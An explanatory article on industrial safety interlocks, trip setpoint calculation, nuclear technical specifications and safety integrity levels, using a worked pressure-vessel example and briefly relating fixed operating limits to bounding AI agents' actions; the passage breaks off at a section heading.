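# Safety interlocks and safe operating limits in automated plants, and what they teach about bounding AI actions

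## Why hazardous plants separate control from protection

Refineries, chemical works, offshore oil platforms and nuclear power stations run largely under automatic control. Instruments measure pressures, temperatures, flows and levels, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those measurements near their targets, without anyone approving each adjustment. Engineers call this automation the basic process control system, or "the controller". Most such plants also have a safety instrumented system, or "trip system", with its own instruments and valves. It stays idle in normal running and stops the process when a measurement crosses a limit that engineers fixed before start-up.

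A single vessel can show how control and protection fit together. It holds gas at 15 bar, roughly fifteen times atmospheric pressure, and a controller keeps it there by throttling a valve on the feed line. The steel may rupture above 20 bar, so something has to deal with any fault before the pressure rises by more than 5 bar.

### The layers around one vessel

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards in this field. Its standard for process plants, *Functional safety* (2016), starts from the view that the best protection is usually an inherently safe design, such as a vessel strong enough to withstand any pressure in the feed line. Such a design isn't always practical, so most plants add layers of protection, each of which matters only if the ones before it have failed. The nuclear industry, where the idea began, calls this defence in depth.

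If a valve downstream of the vessel closes unexpectedly, gas keeps coming in but cannot get out, and the pressure rises. *Safety Instrumented Systems* (Lundteigen, 2026), a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, follows such a build-up through the layers. Suppose the alarm sounds at 16 bar, the trip system acts at 17 and a relief valve opens at 18. These figures are illustrative; engineers calculate real settings to allow for measurement error and for how fast the pressure can climb.

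The controller responds first by gradually closing the feed valve, which is usually enough. If the pressure still reaches 16 bar, an alarm sounds in the control room and an operator has some time to find the cause or shut the feed by hand. This layer is less reliable than it looks. In *Control systems*, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) assumes that even in a well-designed system an operator will typically fail to take the correct action about one time in ten.

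At 17 bar the trip system closes a separate shutdown valve on the feed line. This is a safety instrumented function, the term for a single protective action of a trip system, and a large plant has many. If the shutdown valve sticks and the pressure reaches 18 bar, the relief valve opens. The simplest relief valves are purely mechanical. The gas pushes a disc up against a spring and escapes through a pipe to a flare, which burns it. Because such a valve has no electronics, it works in a total power failure, and engineers do not count it as a safety instrumented function.

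If the relief valve fails too, the vessel may leak or burst, and the remaining layers can only limit the harm. Gas detectors set off an emergency shutdown of the whole site, which also cuts power to equipment that might ignite the gas. Drains and barriers contain the spill. The last layers are firefighting and evacuation.

### Why one system does not do both jobs

The trouble in that example came from outside the controller, but it can also start inside it. Suppose the controller's pressure transmitter sticks at 14.8 bar. The controller opens the feed valve to raise the reading to 15, and when the reading does not change, the controller opens the valve further. The real pressure passes 16 bar while the control room screen still shows 14.8. If the alarm uses the same transmitter, it does not sound. Lundteigen points out that operators often depend on the controller for information and the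 means to act, so the controller and the operator are not fully independent layers.

A trip function that shared the controller's transmitter and computer would fail when the controller did. With a separate transmitter, the trip system measures 17 bar and closes the valve, whatever state the controller is in.

For this reason, HSE tells its assessors to treat a controller failure as a possible cause of an accident, and not to count the controller as a safeguard. The lowest dangerous failure rate that HSE lets a company claim for an ordinary controller is one in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years of continuous running. Even at that rate, a site with fifty independent controllers would have to plan on four or five dangerous failures a year.

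Separation also reduces what companies have to prove when they change a controller. They install controllers mainly for economic reasons, and they want to retune and upgrade them. They can do so fairly freely if the vessel's safety rests on a separate, simpler system that seldom changes. The process standard has also tightened its definition of a basic process control system. The 2003 edition allowed such a system to perform protective functions as long as they fell below the lowest band of required reliability. In the 2016 edition, IEC defined it as a system that performs no safety instrumented function.

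The quality of the controller still matters. A bad controller drives the vessel to 17 bar more often, and each time, the trip system could fail. HSE therefore asks that controller failures not require the trip system to act more often than its designers assumed.

Separating control from protection requires a margin between normal operation and harm. The vessel has a margin of 5 bar, and the time the pressure takes to rise that far. Railway signalling has almost none, because a wrong green light is itself the hazard. Lundteigen explains that where a failure of normal operation can lead directly to a loss of safety, engineers cannot always separate the two systems and have to build the control system itself to safety standards. Separation may also be unnecessary where the hazard is small. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases its guidance for research reactors and other non-power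 facilities on the principle that most of them can pose an acceptably small risk without separation.

### One trip, from sensor to valve

A trip system has three parts: sensors, a logic solver and what engineers call final elements, usually valves or circuit breakers.

The sensor on the vessel is a second pressure transmitter. Say it covers 0 to 25 bar and sends its reading as an electric current between 4 and 20 milliamps, a common convention. At 15 bar it sends 13.6 milliamps, and at 17 bar about 14.9. The scale starts at 4 milliamps rather than 0 so that a broken wire, which carries no current, isn't mistaken for a reading of 0 bar.

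The logic solver, a specialised computer or a set of relays, repeatedly compares this reading with the trip setpoint, the value at which the system has to act. Engineers label that value "high-high" to distinguish it from the "high" value that triggers the alarm. When the reading passes the trip setpoint, the logic solver switches its output off.

Until then, the output powers a solenoid valve, a small electrically operated valve that lets compressed air through to the shutdown valve. The air holds the shutdown valve open against a strong spring. When the current stops, the solenoid valve releases the air, the spring closes the shutdown valve, and the feed stops. According to HSE, actuators, the mechanisms that move the valves, are frequently the least reliable part of a trip. HSE also warns against assuming that a control valve, which normally runs partly open, can shut off a line completely,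 and this is one reason to give the trip system its own valve.

The trip system acts by switching something off, so the vessel needs electricity and air to keep running but not to stop. A cut cable, a dead power supply or a burst air hose closes the valve, just as high pressure would. Engineers call such equipment fail-safe. Its drawback is the spurious trip, a shutdown with no hazard present, which Lundteigen treats as a consequence of putting safety ahead of production.

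The valve closes on loss of power because closed is the safe direction for this vessel. The safe state is the condition in which the hazard is gone or under control, and it differs from one process to the next. Some chemical reactions have to run to completion, since stopping them halfway could let them run away. Nuclear reactor fuel keeps giving off heat for weeks or months after shutdown, so cooling must continue. An aircraft has to keep flying until it reaches an airport. In such cases a spring is not enough, because the protective action itself may need power to pump cooling water or inject a chemical that stops a reaction. Engineers then add batteries, pressurised reservoirs or standby supplies, and the trip system can be no more dependable than those supplies.

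Sometimes no single state is safe in every situation. An airbag that inflates without a crash can make the driver lose control. Lundteigen advises choosing the safe state for the most critical mode of operation, which leaves some risk in the other modes.

### Envelopes, demands, interlocks and bypasses

HSE distinguishes the normal operating limits that the controller maintains from the safe operating limits that the trip system enforces. The safe operating envelope is the range of conditions inside the safe limits, where somebody has shown that the process is safe to run. It usually has more than one dimension. For example, steel weakens as it heats up, so a vessel that withstands 20 bar when cool may not withstand it when hot.

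Engineers call it a demand when the process reaches a trip setpoint and the trip system has to act. Spurious trips and tests do not count as demands. Shutdown functions in process plants typically face no more than one demand a year on average, so the IEC standards class them as "low-demand". A shutdown valve may therefore stay open for a very long time, and without periodic tests nobody would know whether it could still close.

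An interlock is logic that blocks an action, or forces one, unless stated conditions are met. If the vessel has a cleaning hatch, an interlock can keep it locked while there is pressure inside. The plant keeps running, but neither the operator nor the controller can open the hatch. Once the pressure has gone, the lock releases without anyone resetting it. A trip stops a process that is already under way, and HSE's position is that it should not reset itself unless someone has properly justified the exception. If the vessel's trip reset itself, it would reopen the feed as soon as the pressure fell below 17 bar. The original fault would still be there, so the pressure would climb back to the limit again and again. People in plants often call a trip an interlock too, which is reasonable in so far as it forces a shutdown.

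A bypass is any action or device that prevents all or part of the trip system from working. It is also called an override, inhibit, force or defeat. IEC lists several forms: blocking the sensor's signal before it reaches the trip logic, holding the output in its normal state, forcing an input to a chosen value through an engineering tool, or running a pipe around the shutdown valve. Bypasses have legitimate uses, such as testing. To test the vessel's transmitter, technicians isolate it and pump its tubing up to the setpoint, which shuts down the plant unless someone in the control room first inhibits the output. While the inhibit is on, the trip system may not respond if the vessel's pressure really does rise to 17 bar.

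### Judgement before and after

Nobody approves the controller's adjustments to the feed valve, and nobody approves the trip. People do their judging at other times.

Engineers do much of the thinking behind a plant's protection before start-up. They ask what could go wrong with the vessel, how often, and with what consequences. From the answers they decide whether it needs a high-pressure trip, which state is safe, where the setpoint belongs, how quickly the valve must close, and how reliable the whole function has to be. They can spend weeks consulting colleagues, disagreeing, and redoing the calculations, because they don't have to respond to rising pressure at the same time.

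HSE asks that a protection system indicate both that a demand occurred and that the necessary actions followed. After a trip, engineers can use that record to find out why the pressure reached 17 bar, whether the valve closed in time, and whether demands are arriving more often than the design assumed. According to Lundteigen, a trip system may stay in service for 15 to 30 years, and when a function falls short of its requirement, the remedies are to modify the design, replace unreliable devices or test more often.

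Between those two occasions the controller can act at machine speed. People do not approve each move. Instead, they set a boundary that the moves have to stay inside, and a separate system enforces it. Operators still answer alarms in the control room and can shut the plant down by hand, but the vessel's safety does not depend on their keeping up with the controller.

This arrangement depends on being able to measure a quantity that tracks the danger, knowing in advance how much of it is too much, and having a safe way to stop. A pressure vessel meets these conditions about as well as anything does. It is much less clear whether they hold for AI agents, which are AI models that take actions through software tools, such as running commands or sending payments. Even for a pressure vessel, a limit set in advance covers only the hazards someone anticipated, and a review after a rupture comes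 too late to prevent the damage.

### The standards

IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety systems built from electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. The current edition, the second, dates from 2010. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third, and the IEC draft clarifies how artificial intelligence falls within the standard's scope.

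IEC 61511, first published in 2003, adapts the general standard to process plants. The second edition, published in 2016, added requirements for assessing security risks and managing changes. It was amended in 2017 and is still the edition in the set that IEC (2026) put on sale in February. The standard applies to chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation, and it covers a trip system from the first hazard analysis to decommissioning. It sorts protective functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels, but leaves the plant's own engineers to work out which band a given vessel needs. National regulations take precedence over the standard, though regulators may rely on it. HSE's *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, written for those who assess control and instrumentation at British major-hazard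 sites, cites it as an example of accepted good practice.

Nuclear plants follow separate rules. IEC 61513 adapts the general standard for them, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes a guide, *Design of Instrumentation and Control Systems for Nuclear Power Plants* (2016). In the United States, the NRC writes standards from the engineering body IEEE into its regulations, and the version that applies to a plant depends partly on when the plant was licensed. The American design criteria for reactors, in Appendix A of 10 CFR Part 50, include one headed "Separation of Protection and Control Systems". The NRC has proposed a 553-page overhaul of the licensing rules around these criteria. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) described it as possibly the most consequential in a generation.

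## How operating limits and trip settings are calculated

Engineers calculate alarm, trip and relief settings by working backwards from the harm they want to prevent. They take the pressure the steel can bear, subtract how much the pressure will rise while the trip is acting, and then subtract the possible instrument error. For a vessel that may rupture above 20 bar, an alarm at 16 bar, a trip at 17 and a relief valve at 18 are convenient round numbers rather than calculated settings. American nuclear regulation describes this method publicly and in detail, because the resulting numbers become part of a reactor's licence.

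### Five limits, one inside the other

The controller holds the vessel's pressure within the normal operating range, say 14.5 to 15.5 bar, and the edge of that range is the innermost limit. The alarm is next, followed by the trip setpoint, the analytical limit and the safety limit, here 20 bar. The analytical limit is the value at which the safety analysis assumes that the trip acts. It exists only in the calculations, and no device in the plant responds to it.

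Analysts find this value by modelling accidents, according to *Methodologies for the Determination of Setpoints for Nuclear Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2000), a recommended practice from the International Society of Automation (ISA). Their models cover the thermal, hydraulic and mechanical behaviour of the process and assume an instrument response time, but they normally leave out instrument accuracy. Some plants used to include that uncertainty in the accident analysis. ISA accepts that this can protect a plant equally well, but the industry now prefers to calculate the uncertainty separately, where others can check it.

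Suppose the worst fault the vessel's analysts consider raises the pressure by 0.2 bar per second, and the transmitter, logic solver, solenoid valve and shutdown valve together need 5 seconds to stop the feed. The pressure rises 1 bar in that time, so the trip has to start by the time the true pressure reaches 19 bar, which is the analytical limit.

The process safety time is the interval between a fault and the harm it would cause if nothing intervened. If the vessel's pressure rises from 15 bar at 0.2 bar per second, the process safety time is 25 seconds. Detecting the fault, deciding to trip and closing the valve must all happen within that time.

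### From 19 bar to 18.6

If the transmitter were perfect, engineers could set the trip at 19 bar. A transmitter that reads low, however, will show 19 only after the true pressure has gone past it. For a variable that is dangerous when it rises, the usual calculation is:

trip setpoint = analytical limit − bias − √(e₁² + e₂² + e₃² + …)

Each *e* is a random error, which may push the reading either way. The bias is an error that always has the same sign. (For a variable that is dangerous when it falls, such as the water level in a reactor, engineers add the allowances to the analytical limit instead.)

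Say the vessel's transmitter has three random errors: 0.2 bar from changes in the surrounding temperature, 0.15 bar from drift since its last calibration, and 0.1 bar from the calibration equipment. About a metre of water trapped in a rising stretch of its tubing also makes it read 0.1 bar low. The squares of the random errors add up to 0.0725, and the square root of that is 0.27 bar. The setpoint is therefore 19 − 0.1 − 0.27, or about 18.6 bar.

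Adding the three random errors directly would give 0.45 bar, which is the right allowance only if all three reach their worst values at once and in the same direction. Independent errors rarely do that, so engineers take the square root of the sum of their squares instead. This method is not valid when several errors share a cause. If a hot afternoon both disturbed the transmitter and sped up its drift, those two errors would tend to grow together, and engineers would have to add them directly.

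The method also needs a rule for how big each *e* should be, and for a long time it had none. The 2018 edition of ISA's setpoint standard supplied one, and NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021), the fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.105, endorses that edition. Each random term must now be large enough to cover at least 95 percent of errors, and engineers must have enough data to be 95 percent confident that it does. Where they have too few measurements, they must choose a bounding value and document why it bounds the error. Companies may use a different method if they can justify it to the NRC, since a regulatory guide is not a regulation.

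A 95 percent band leaves out 5 percent of errors. If the errors are symmetric, half of those lie on the safe side, so the vessel's trip would start above 19 bar in about one case in forty. That matters only if the fault is also as fast, and the valve as slow, as the analysts assumed for the worst case.

The vessel's limits, and the time the pressure takes to reach each one after the worst fault, now look like this:

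| Limit | Pressure | Time after the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Normal operating point | 15 bar | 0 seconds |
| Alarm | 17 bar | 10 seconds |
| Trip setpoint | 18.6 bar | 18 seconds |
| Analytical limit | 19 bar | 20 seconds |
| Safety limit | 20 bar | 25 seconds |

With perfectly accurate instruments, the feed would stop after about 23 seconds, at 19.6 bar. The other 0.4 bar is the allowance for error.

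### Eight seconds for the operator

With the alarm at 17 bar, the operator has about 8 seconds to notice it, work out what it means, choose a response and carry it out before the trip acts. HSE's assumption that operators fail about one time in ten applies to a well-designed system, and this one leaves too little time for a human response to qualify. Engineers should therefore give the alarm no credit against this fault.

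Moving the alarm would not give the operator enough time. An alarm at 16 bar would leave 13 seconds to respond, and ten minutes of warning would require 120 bar of extra margin, six times the pressure the vessel can hold.

The same alarm is useful against a slow fault. If a leaking feed valve raises the pressure by 0.2 bar per minute, the operator has about eight minutes between 17 bar and the trip, enough to find the leak or shut the feed by hand. Whether a person can serve as a layer of protection depends on how fast the fault develops, and a plant with both slow and fast faults needs the automatic trip for the fast ones.

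### How American reactors write limits into the licence

Under 10 CFR 50.36 (eCFR's *Technical specifications*), the NRC attaches a set of technical specifications to every American power reactor's operating licence. The licence holder derives them from its own safety analysis, and the plant may not run in conditions that the analysis did not cover. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text on boiling-water reactors, gives a simple example. If the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (about 91 bar), the specifications set the same figure as the limit.

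Four categories do most of the work. Two more cover design features, such as materials, and administrative controls, such as staffing and procedures.

| Category | What it fixes | Vessel equivalent | What the company must do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety limit | The value a process variable must not pass, to protect a physical barrier against release | 20 bar | Shut down, notify the NRC and find the cause; restart only with the Commission's authorisation |
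| Limiting safety system setting | The setting of an automatic protective device | Trip at 18.6 bar | If the automatic system does not work as required, take appropriate action, possibly including shutdown; notify the NRC and find the cause |
| Limiting condition for operation | The lowest equipment capability or performance that safe running requires | A working transmitter and a valve that closes fast enough | Shut down, or follow a remedy that the specifications permit, until the plant meets the condition again |
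| Surveillance requirement | Tests, calibrations and inspections | A yearly test of the trip | Treat equipment that fails as not meeting its limiting condition; after a missed test, assess the risk before delaying it |

A boiling-water reactor has only four safety limits. The first caps reactor power when pressure or flow is low. The second applies when both are high, and keeps each fuel bundle's power below the level at which boiling could stop cooling the fuel properly. The third caps coolant pressure, and the fourth sets a minimum water level in the reactor vessel. The specifications contain many more limiting conditions, because so much equipment has to work to keep the reactor within the four limits.

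A reactor that shuts down automatically at the correct trip setting has done what its designers intended, and 50.36 does not require the company to get the Commission's authorisation before restarting it. The company does need that authorisation after the reactor passes a safety limit, because either the protection failed or the analysis behind it was wrong, and someone outside the company must also judge whether it has understood why.

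Limiting conditions keep the analysis's assumptions true. The vessel's setpoint is right only if the trip takes no more than 5 seconds. If wear slowed the shutdown valve so that the trip took 8 seconds, the pressure would rise 1.6 bar after the trip started, and even a perfectly accurate trip at 18.6 bar would let it reach 20.2 bar. The same problem affects a reactor's control rods, which absorb neutrons to stop the chain reaction. Accident analysts assume that the rods enter the core within a certain time, but rods slow down with age and wear. The specifications therefore limit the insertion time, and technicians measure it periodically.

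When equipment does not meet its requirements, the specifications usually give the company a fixed time to repair it or take some other step. A reactor can therefore run for a limited time with part of its protection out of service, on the judgement that the remaining equipment is good enough for that long.

### A different list for newer designs

Companies have been able to choose a separate set of reactor licensing rules, Part 53, since 29 April 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. The NRC wrote Part 53 to suit a wider range of reactor technologies. It finished the rules more than a year before the deadline set by a 2019 law, Nuclear News reported in *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

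The counterpart of 50.36 is 10 CFR 53.710 (eCFR, *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components*). It keeps limiting conditions and surveillance for safety-related equipment, in nearly the same wording. It also requires operating limits wherever exceeding one could stop the plant from performing a required safety function, but has no separate categories for safety limits or limiting safety system settings. The older rule is based on physical barriers, which suits a reactor with metal-clad fuel inside a pressure vessel. Basing the limits on safety functions, as Part 53 does, leaves designers more freedom in how to provide those functions.

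The section also doesn't explicitly require a plant to shut down after exceeding an operating limit, or to wait for the Commission's approval before restarting. Section 50.36 requires both when a safety limit is exceeded. When a limiting condition isn't met, 53.710 still requires shutdown or a permitted remedy.

Its most distinctive requirement is a limit on the inventory of radioactive material that an accident could release. This limit reduces how much harm an accident can do even if every trip fails, whereas a pressure limit works only if something acts when the pressure reaches it.

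### Drift and the tests that catch it

Instruments drift, so a trip set at 18.6 bar may act at 18.7 bar a year later without any obvious fault. This happened so often at American reactors in the 1970s that the industry changed how it calculates setpoints.

Reactor operators had to report every setpoint they found outside its permitted range. NRC's *Set Point Drift in Instrumentation* describes a review by the agency's independent advisers of all event reports from 1976 to 1978. Setpoint drift accounted for 10 percent of them, an average of 258 a year. The reviewers proposed repairing and recalibrating instruments that had failed, and leaving more room between setpoints and limits to allow for the ordinary inaccuracy of the rest. ISA had started work on a setpoint standard in the mid-1970s in response to the large number of drift reports. It published the standard in 1982, and the NRC endorsed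 it in 1986.

The NRC judged the danger from drift to be very small, but did not try to quantify it because drift would affect every accident analysis. It gave two good reasons for thinking the danger small. Most protective actions can be triggered by several different kinds of measurement, and regular tests limit how far any instrument can drift. The agency also pointed to duplicate instruments, but this reason is weaker because, as it conceded, identical instruments in identical conditions may well drift together.

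Its remaining argument was that measurements change quickly in a serious accident, so drift delays the trip only slightly. On the vessel, 0.2 bar of drift delays the trip by only one second, but the trip still acts at a pressure 0.2 bar too high, however fast the pressure is rising. The argument is therefore less reassuring where the harm comes from the peak pressure itself than where it comes from lost time.

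Engineers define an allowable value, the furthest a trip setpoint may have moved by the time of a test before someone has to act. A test could reveal two of the vessel's random errors, drift and test-equipment error. Together they come to 0.18 bar by the square-root method, so for a setpoint of 18.6 bar, an allowable value of about 18.8 bar would be reasonable. If technicians find the trip acting at 18.7 bar, they reset it to 18.6. If they find it at 18.9, the vessel may have lacked its intended protection for some time, and the company has to find out why.

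The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Proposed Final Revision 3 to Regulatory Guide 1.105* (1999), traced setpoint problems partly to plants' inconsistent definitions of the allowable value. The committee also recorded a dispute over which setting was legally binding. NRC staff had chosen the allowable value. The reactor maker Westinghouse argued for the trip setpoint, because technicians control the value they set but not the value they find at the next check. Everyone agreed that safety did not depend on the choice, and the revised guide permitted either.

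Westinghouse had a point that an instrument can pass its test despite drifting too far. One that drifts twice as far as its maker promised may still stay below the allowable value, so technicians could reset it and pass it every year. An instrument that drifts to 18.2 bar performs just as badly but also passes, because its error is on the safe side.

In 2006 the NRC set out a stricter position, under which technicians compare the setpoint they find with a tolerance band. If the setpoint is above or below the band, they must check at once whether the instrument is working properly before returning it to service.

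The band makes it harder to decide how much drift to expect. In an NRC example, a transmitter runs for 24 months between calibrations, and its maker promises drift of no more than 0.25 percent of the instrument's span every six months. The total is 1 percent if drift accumulates steadily, or 0.5 percent by the square-root method if the drift in each period is independent. On the vessel's 25-bar transmitter, those totals are 0.25 and 0.125 bar.

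It is cautious to assume more drift when calculating the setpoint, because this leaves more room below the analytical limit. Assuming less drift is safer when judging a test, since a wide band would hide a failing instrument. ISA's 2018 standard makes this distinction explicitly. On the vessel, using the larger drift estimate instead of the smaller one moves the setpoint by less than 0.1 bar but doubles the drift that technicians would accept as normal.

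### Who may change a limit

A company that wants to change a number in its technical specifications must apply for a licence amendment, which the NRC has to approve. The public can also intervene. The NRC's monthly notice of 14 April (Federal Register, 2026) gave people a month to comment on amendments and two months to request a hearing.

The training manual describes revisions to the specifications as costly and slow, and companies have moved what they can into documents that are easier to change. They can also move setpoints out of the specifications if the NRC reviews and approves their calculation method and a programme for controlling setpoints. They can then recalculate individual settings without a new amendment each time.

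The NRC proposed going further in July 2026. Under the proposal, Patel reports, companies could use estimates of accident risk to show that a plant change needs no prior approval. They could also change some methods of safety analysis without prior approval if they had an NRC-approved programme for checking models and their uncertainties. Such methods produce the analytical limits on which setpoints depend. The proposal would also let applicants offer alternatives to fixed numerical criteria for temperature, pressure or dose. *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that comments closed on 31 August and that NRC chairman Ho Nieh wanted a final rule to reach the commission around the end of the year.

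A second proposal, from September, would change the reporting of non-emergency events and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The industry learned that drift was a general problem through a strict duty to report individually minor events. Some of the paperwork may well be useless, but a regulator that trims such reports should check that it could still spot the next general problem.

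### What margin costs

Nieh said the July proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and margins do have drawbacks. Suppose the vessel's owner lowers the trip from 18.6 to 17 bar to be safer. An upset that raises the pressure to 17.5 bar now stops the plant, even though the controller would have corrected it by itself. To restore the old gap of 3.6 bar between normal running and the trip, the owner would have to run at 13.4 bar instead of 15, and would probably produce less. More shutdowns also mean more restarts, which can be hazardous.

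If the trip were raised to 19 bar, the plant would stop less often, but with the errors at their full allowance the trip would not start until the true pressure was almost 19.4 bar, and the vessel would reach nearly 20.4 bar. The calculated 18.6 bar is therefore the highest acceptable setting. Engineers may have good reasons to set the trip lower, for instance so that it acts before a relief valve that opens at 18 bar.

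Better equipment can ease the trade-off, and the calculation shows which changes would help most. The 5-second response accounts for 1 bar of the 1.37 bar between the safety limit and the setpoint. Cutting the response to 2 seconds would raise the highest permissible setpoint to 19.2 bar. Restricting the feed line enough to halve the fastest possible pressure rise would raise it to 19.1 bar. Halving the transmitter's largest random error would raise it by only about 0.06 bar.

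ISA accepts a simpler method for setpoints that no accident analysis relies on. The advisory committee asked in 1999 for specific guidance on how much simpler the method could be, but in 2021 the NRC still had no specific position on it.

The largest uncertainty in the vessel's setpoint may be whether the analysts found the fastest credible fault, rather than any error in the instruments. If an unforeseen fault raised the pressure by 0.5 bar per second, the pressure could pass 21 bar even if the trip acted at exactly 18.6 bar and the valve closed on time.

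## How much risk reduction a trip function must deliver

A trip set at 18.6 bar protects the vessel only if it works when the pressure reaches that level, and no trip works every time. Engineers express its reliability as a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The maximum acceptable PFD depends on how often the trip is needed, what else could prevent a rupture, and how rare ruptures must be.

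### Finding the causes

Engineers usually begin with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. People who design, operate and maintain the plant go through its drawings one section at a time. As Lundteigen describes it, they combine process parameters, such as flow or pressure, with guide words, such as "no", "more" or "reverse". For "more pressure", they ask what could raise the vessel's pressure, what would happen next and which safeguards already exist. With the guide words, the group considers combinations it might otherwise have missed, but it can still record only the causes that somebody in the group recognises.

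A HAZOP often rates frequency and severity on a scale of 1 to 5, which is too coarse for setting a reliability target. For the severe consequences, engineers then use layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which the Center for Chemical Process Safety developed in the United States. Each severe consequence in the HAZOP becomes an event to prevent, and each of its causes becomes an initiating event with a frequency.

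### Multiplying through the layers

Suppose the vessel can rupture only if the controller fails and drives the feed valve open. The engineers first estimate how often that happens. They use 0.1 per year, or once in ten years, which is slightly more cautious than the lowest rate HSE accepts for an ordinary controller.

They then multiply this frequency by the PFD of each independent layer other than the trip. The relief valve has a PFD of 0.01, so without a trip the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. The result is the same whether the relief valve opens before or after the trip acts, provided that the valve can release gas as fast as the feed line supplies it.

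Next, they compare the result with the frequency the company can tolerate, here 0.00001 per year, or once in 100,000 years. That is a realistic target. According to Lundteigen, the offshore industry often tolerates losing a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years, and the limit for a single event that could cause such a loss is typically ten times lower. She acknowledges that any such threshold means accepting some deaths, however rare.

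Dividing the target by the frequency without a trip gives the requirement:

required PFD = 0.00001 ÷ 0.001 = 0.01

The trip may therefore fail no more than once in a hundred demands.

This calculation gives no credit for operator action, because the worst fault leaves only about 8 seconds between the alarm and the trip. If an analyst credited the alarm anyway, using HSE's figure of one failure in ten, a trip with a PFD of 0.1 would seem good enough, but the vessel would rupture ten times as often as the company intended.

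Other factors in a LOPA need the same scrutiny. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* requires that a layer share no potential common cause of failure with the other layers, that its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures, and that people can check it regularly. The controller can count as a layer when something else caused the upset, but LOPA analysts give it a factor no better than 0.1. They may also include "modifying conditions", such as a rescue team that makes a fire less likely to escalate. Any factor of 0.1 makes the requirement on the trip ten times weaker, even if that factor rests on an optimistic assumption.

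Most events have several causes, and engineers add up their frequencies. Suppose somebody also closes the vessel's outlet by mistake once in ten years, and the controller handles this nine times out of ten. The mistake adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 ruptures a year before the trip, and the required PFD falls from 0.01 to 0.0091. The calculations below include only the single cause.

### The four bands

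For functions that face no more than about one demand a year, IEC's four safety integrity levels, or SILs, are:

| Level | PFD | Failures per demand | Reduction in accident frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
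| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

A SIL applies to one protective function, such as closing the vessel's feed valve on high pressure, not to the whole trip system. The vessel's requirement of exactly 0.01 is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. IEC's table, read literally, puts it in SIL 1, but Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases, which makes this a SIL 2 function.

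IEC has not published its exact reasons for these bands, but Lundteigen (2026) offers a plausible account in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*. A function that fails more than once in ten demands hardly deserves to be called a safety function, and nobody could realistically build one that fails less than once in 100,000 demands. Making each band a factor of ten wide also reflects how uncertain the data are.

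Each SIL covers a wide band of PFDs, so engineers need the required PFD as well as the SIL. If the LOPA had called for a PFD of 0.002, the vessel would need a SIL 2 trip. A trip with a PFD of 0.009 is also SIL 2, but it would let the vessel rupture 4.5 times as often as the target allows.

Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and SIL 2 functions, and occasionally SIL 3, because several layers of protection each provide part of the risk reduction. Many railway signalling functions must reach SIL 4 because they have few other layers to back them up. A higher SIL is not automatically safer for a process plant. Lundteigen points out that it usually means a more complex system, which is harder to maintain and may stop production more often.

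For functions that act more than once a year, or continuously, IEC uses dangerous failures per hour instead of PFD. SIL 2, for example, covers rates from one dangerous failure in 10 million hours to one in a million hours. When demands are that frequent, one may well occur before the next test can reveal a hidden fault.

### One channel and its yearly test

Hidden dangerous failures, such as a shutdown valve stuck open, contribute most to the PFD because they can last until the next test. Failures that close the valve cause spurious trips instead. Automatic diagnostics can reveal some dangerous failures quickly. In an example from Lundteigen, a sensor has three detectable dangerous failures for every hidden one, but the detectable ones account for only about half a percent of its PFD because technicians repair them in eight hours. Detectable failures matter more on the seabed, where retrieving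 a device can take months.

Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures per hour and τ the number of hours between proof tests, which exist to reveal them. Just after a test, the channel is known to work. After *t* hours, the chance that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while the chance is small. It climbs in a nearly straight line from zero to λτ just before the next test, so its average is half of that:

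PFD = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ λt dt = λτ/2

Suppose the vessel's channel, from transmitter to valve, has a λ of 0.000002 per hour, or one hidden failure in about 57 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so with yearly tests the PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.0088. That is in the SIL 2 band and just meets the requirement of 0.01.

Protection declines steadily between tests, which the average doesn't show. The chance that the channel has failed passes 0.01 about seven months after each test and reaches 0.0175 by the end of the year, so the vessel has less protection than it needs for the last five months.

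PFD is proportional to the test interval, so halving the interval halves it and doubling the interval doubles it:

| Test interval | PFD | Band | Ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.0044 | SIL 2 | 1 in 230,000 years |
| 1 year | 0.0088 | SIL 2 | 1 in 114,000 years |
| 2 years | 0.0175 | SIL 1 | 1 in 57,000 years |

The longest test interval that meets the requirement is 10,000 hours, so postponing a yearly test by two months would exceed it. Testing more often shortens the time that a stuck valve stays hidden, but does not make the valve less likely to stick.

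A full test of the shutdown valve may require stopping the process, so companies are less willing to do it often. Between full tests, they can test part of the valve's movement, for example by closing it a fifth of the way. This shows whether the valve is stuck open, but not whether it would seal the line.

### Two channels, or three

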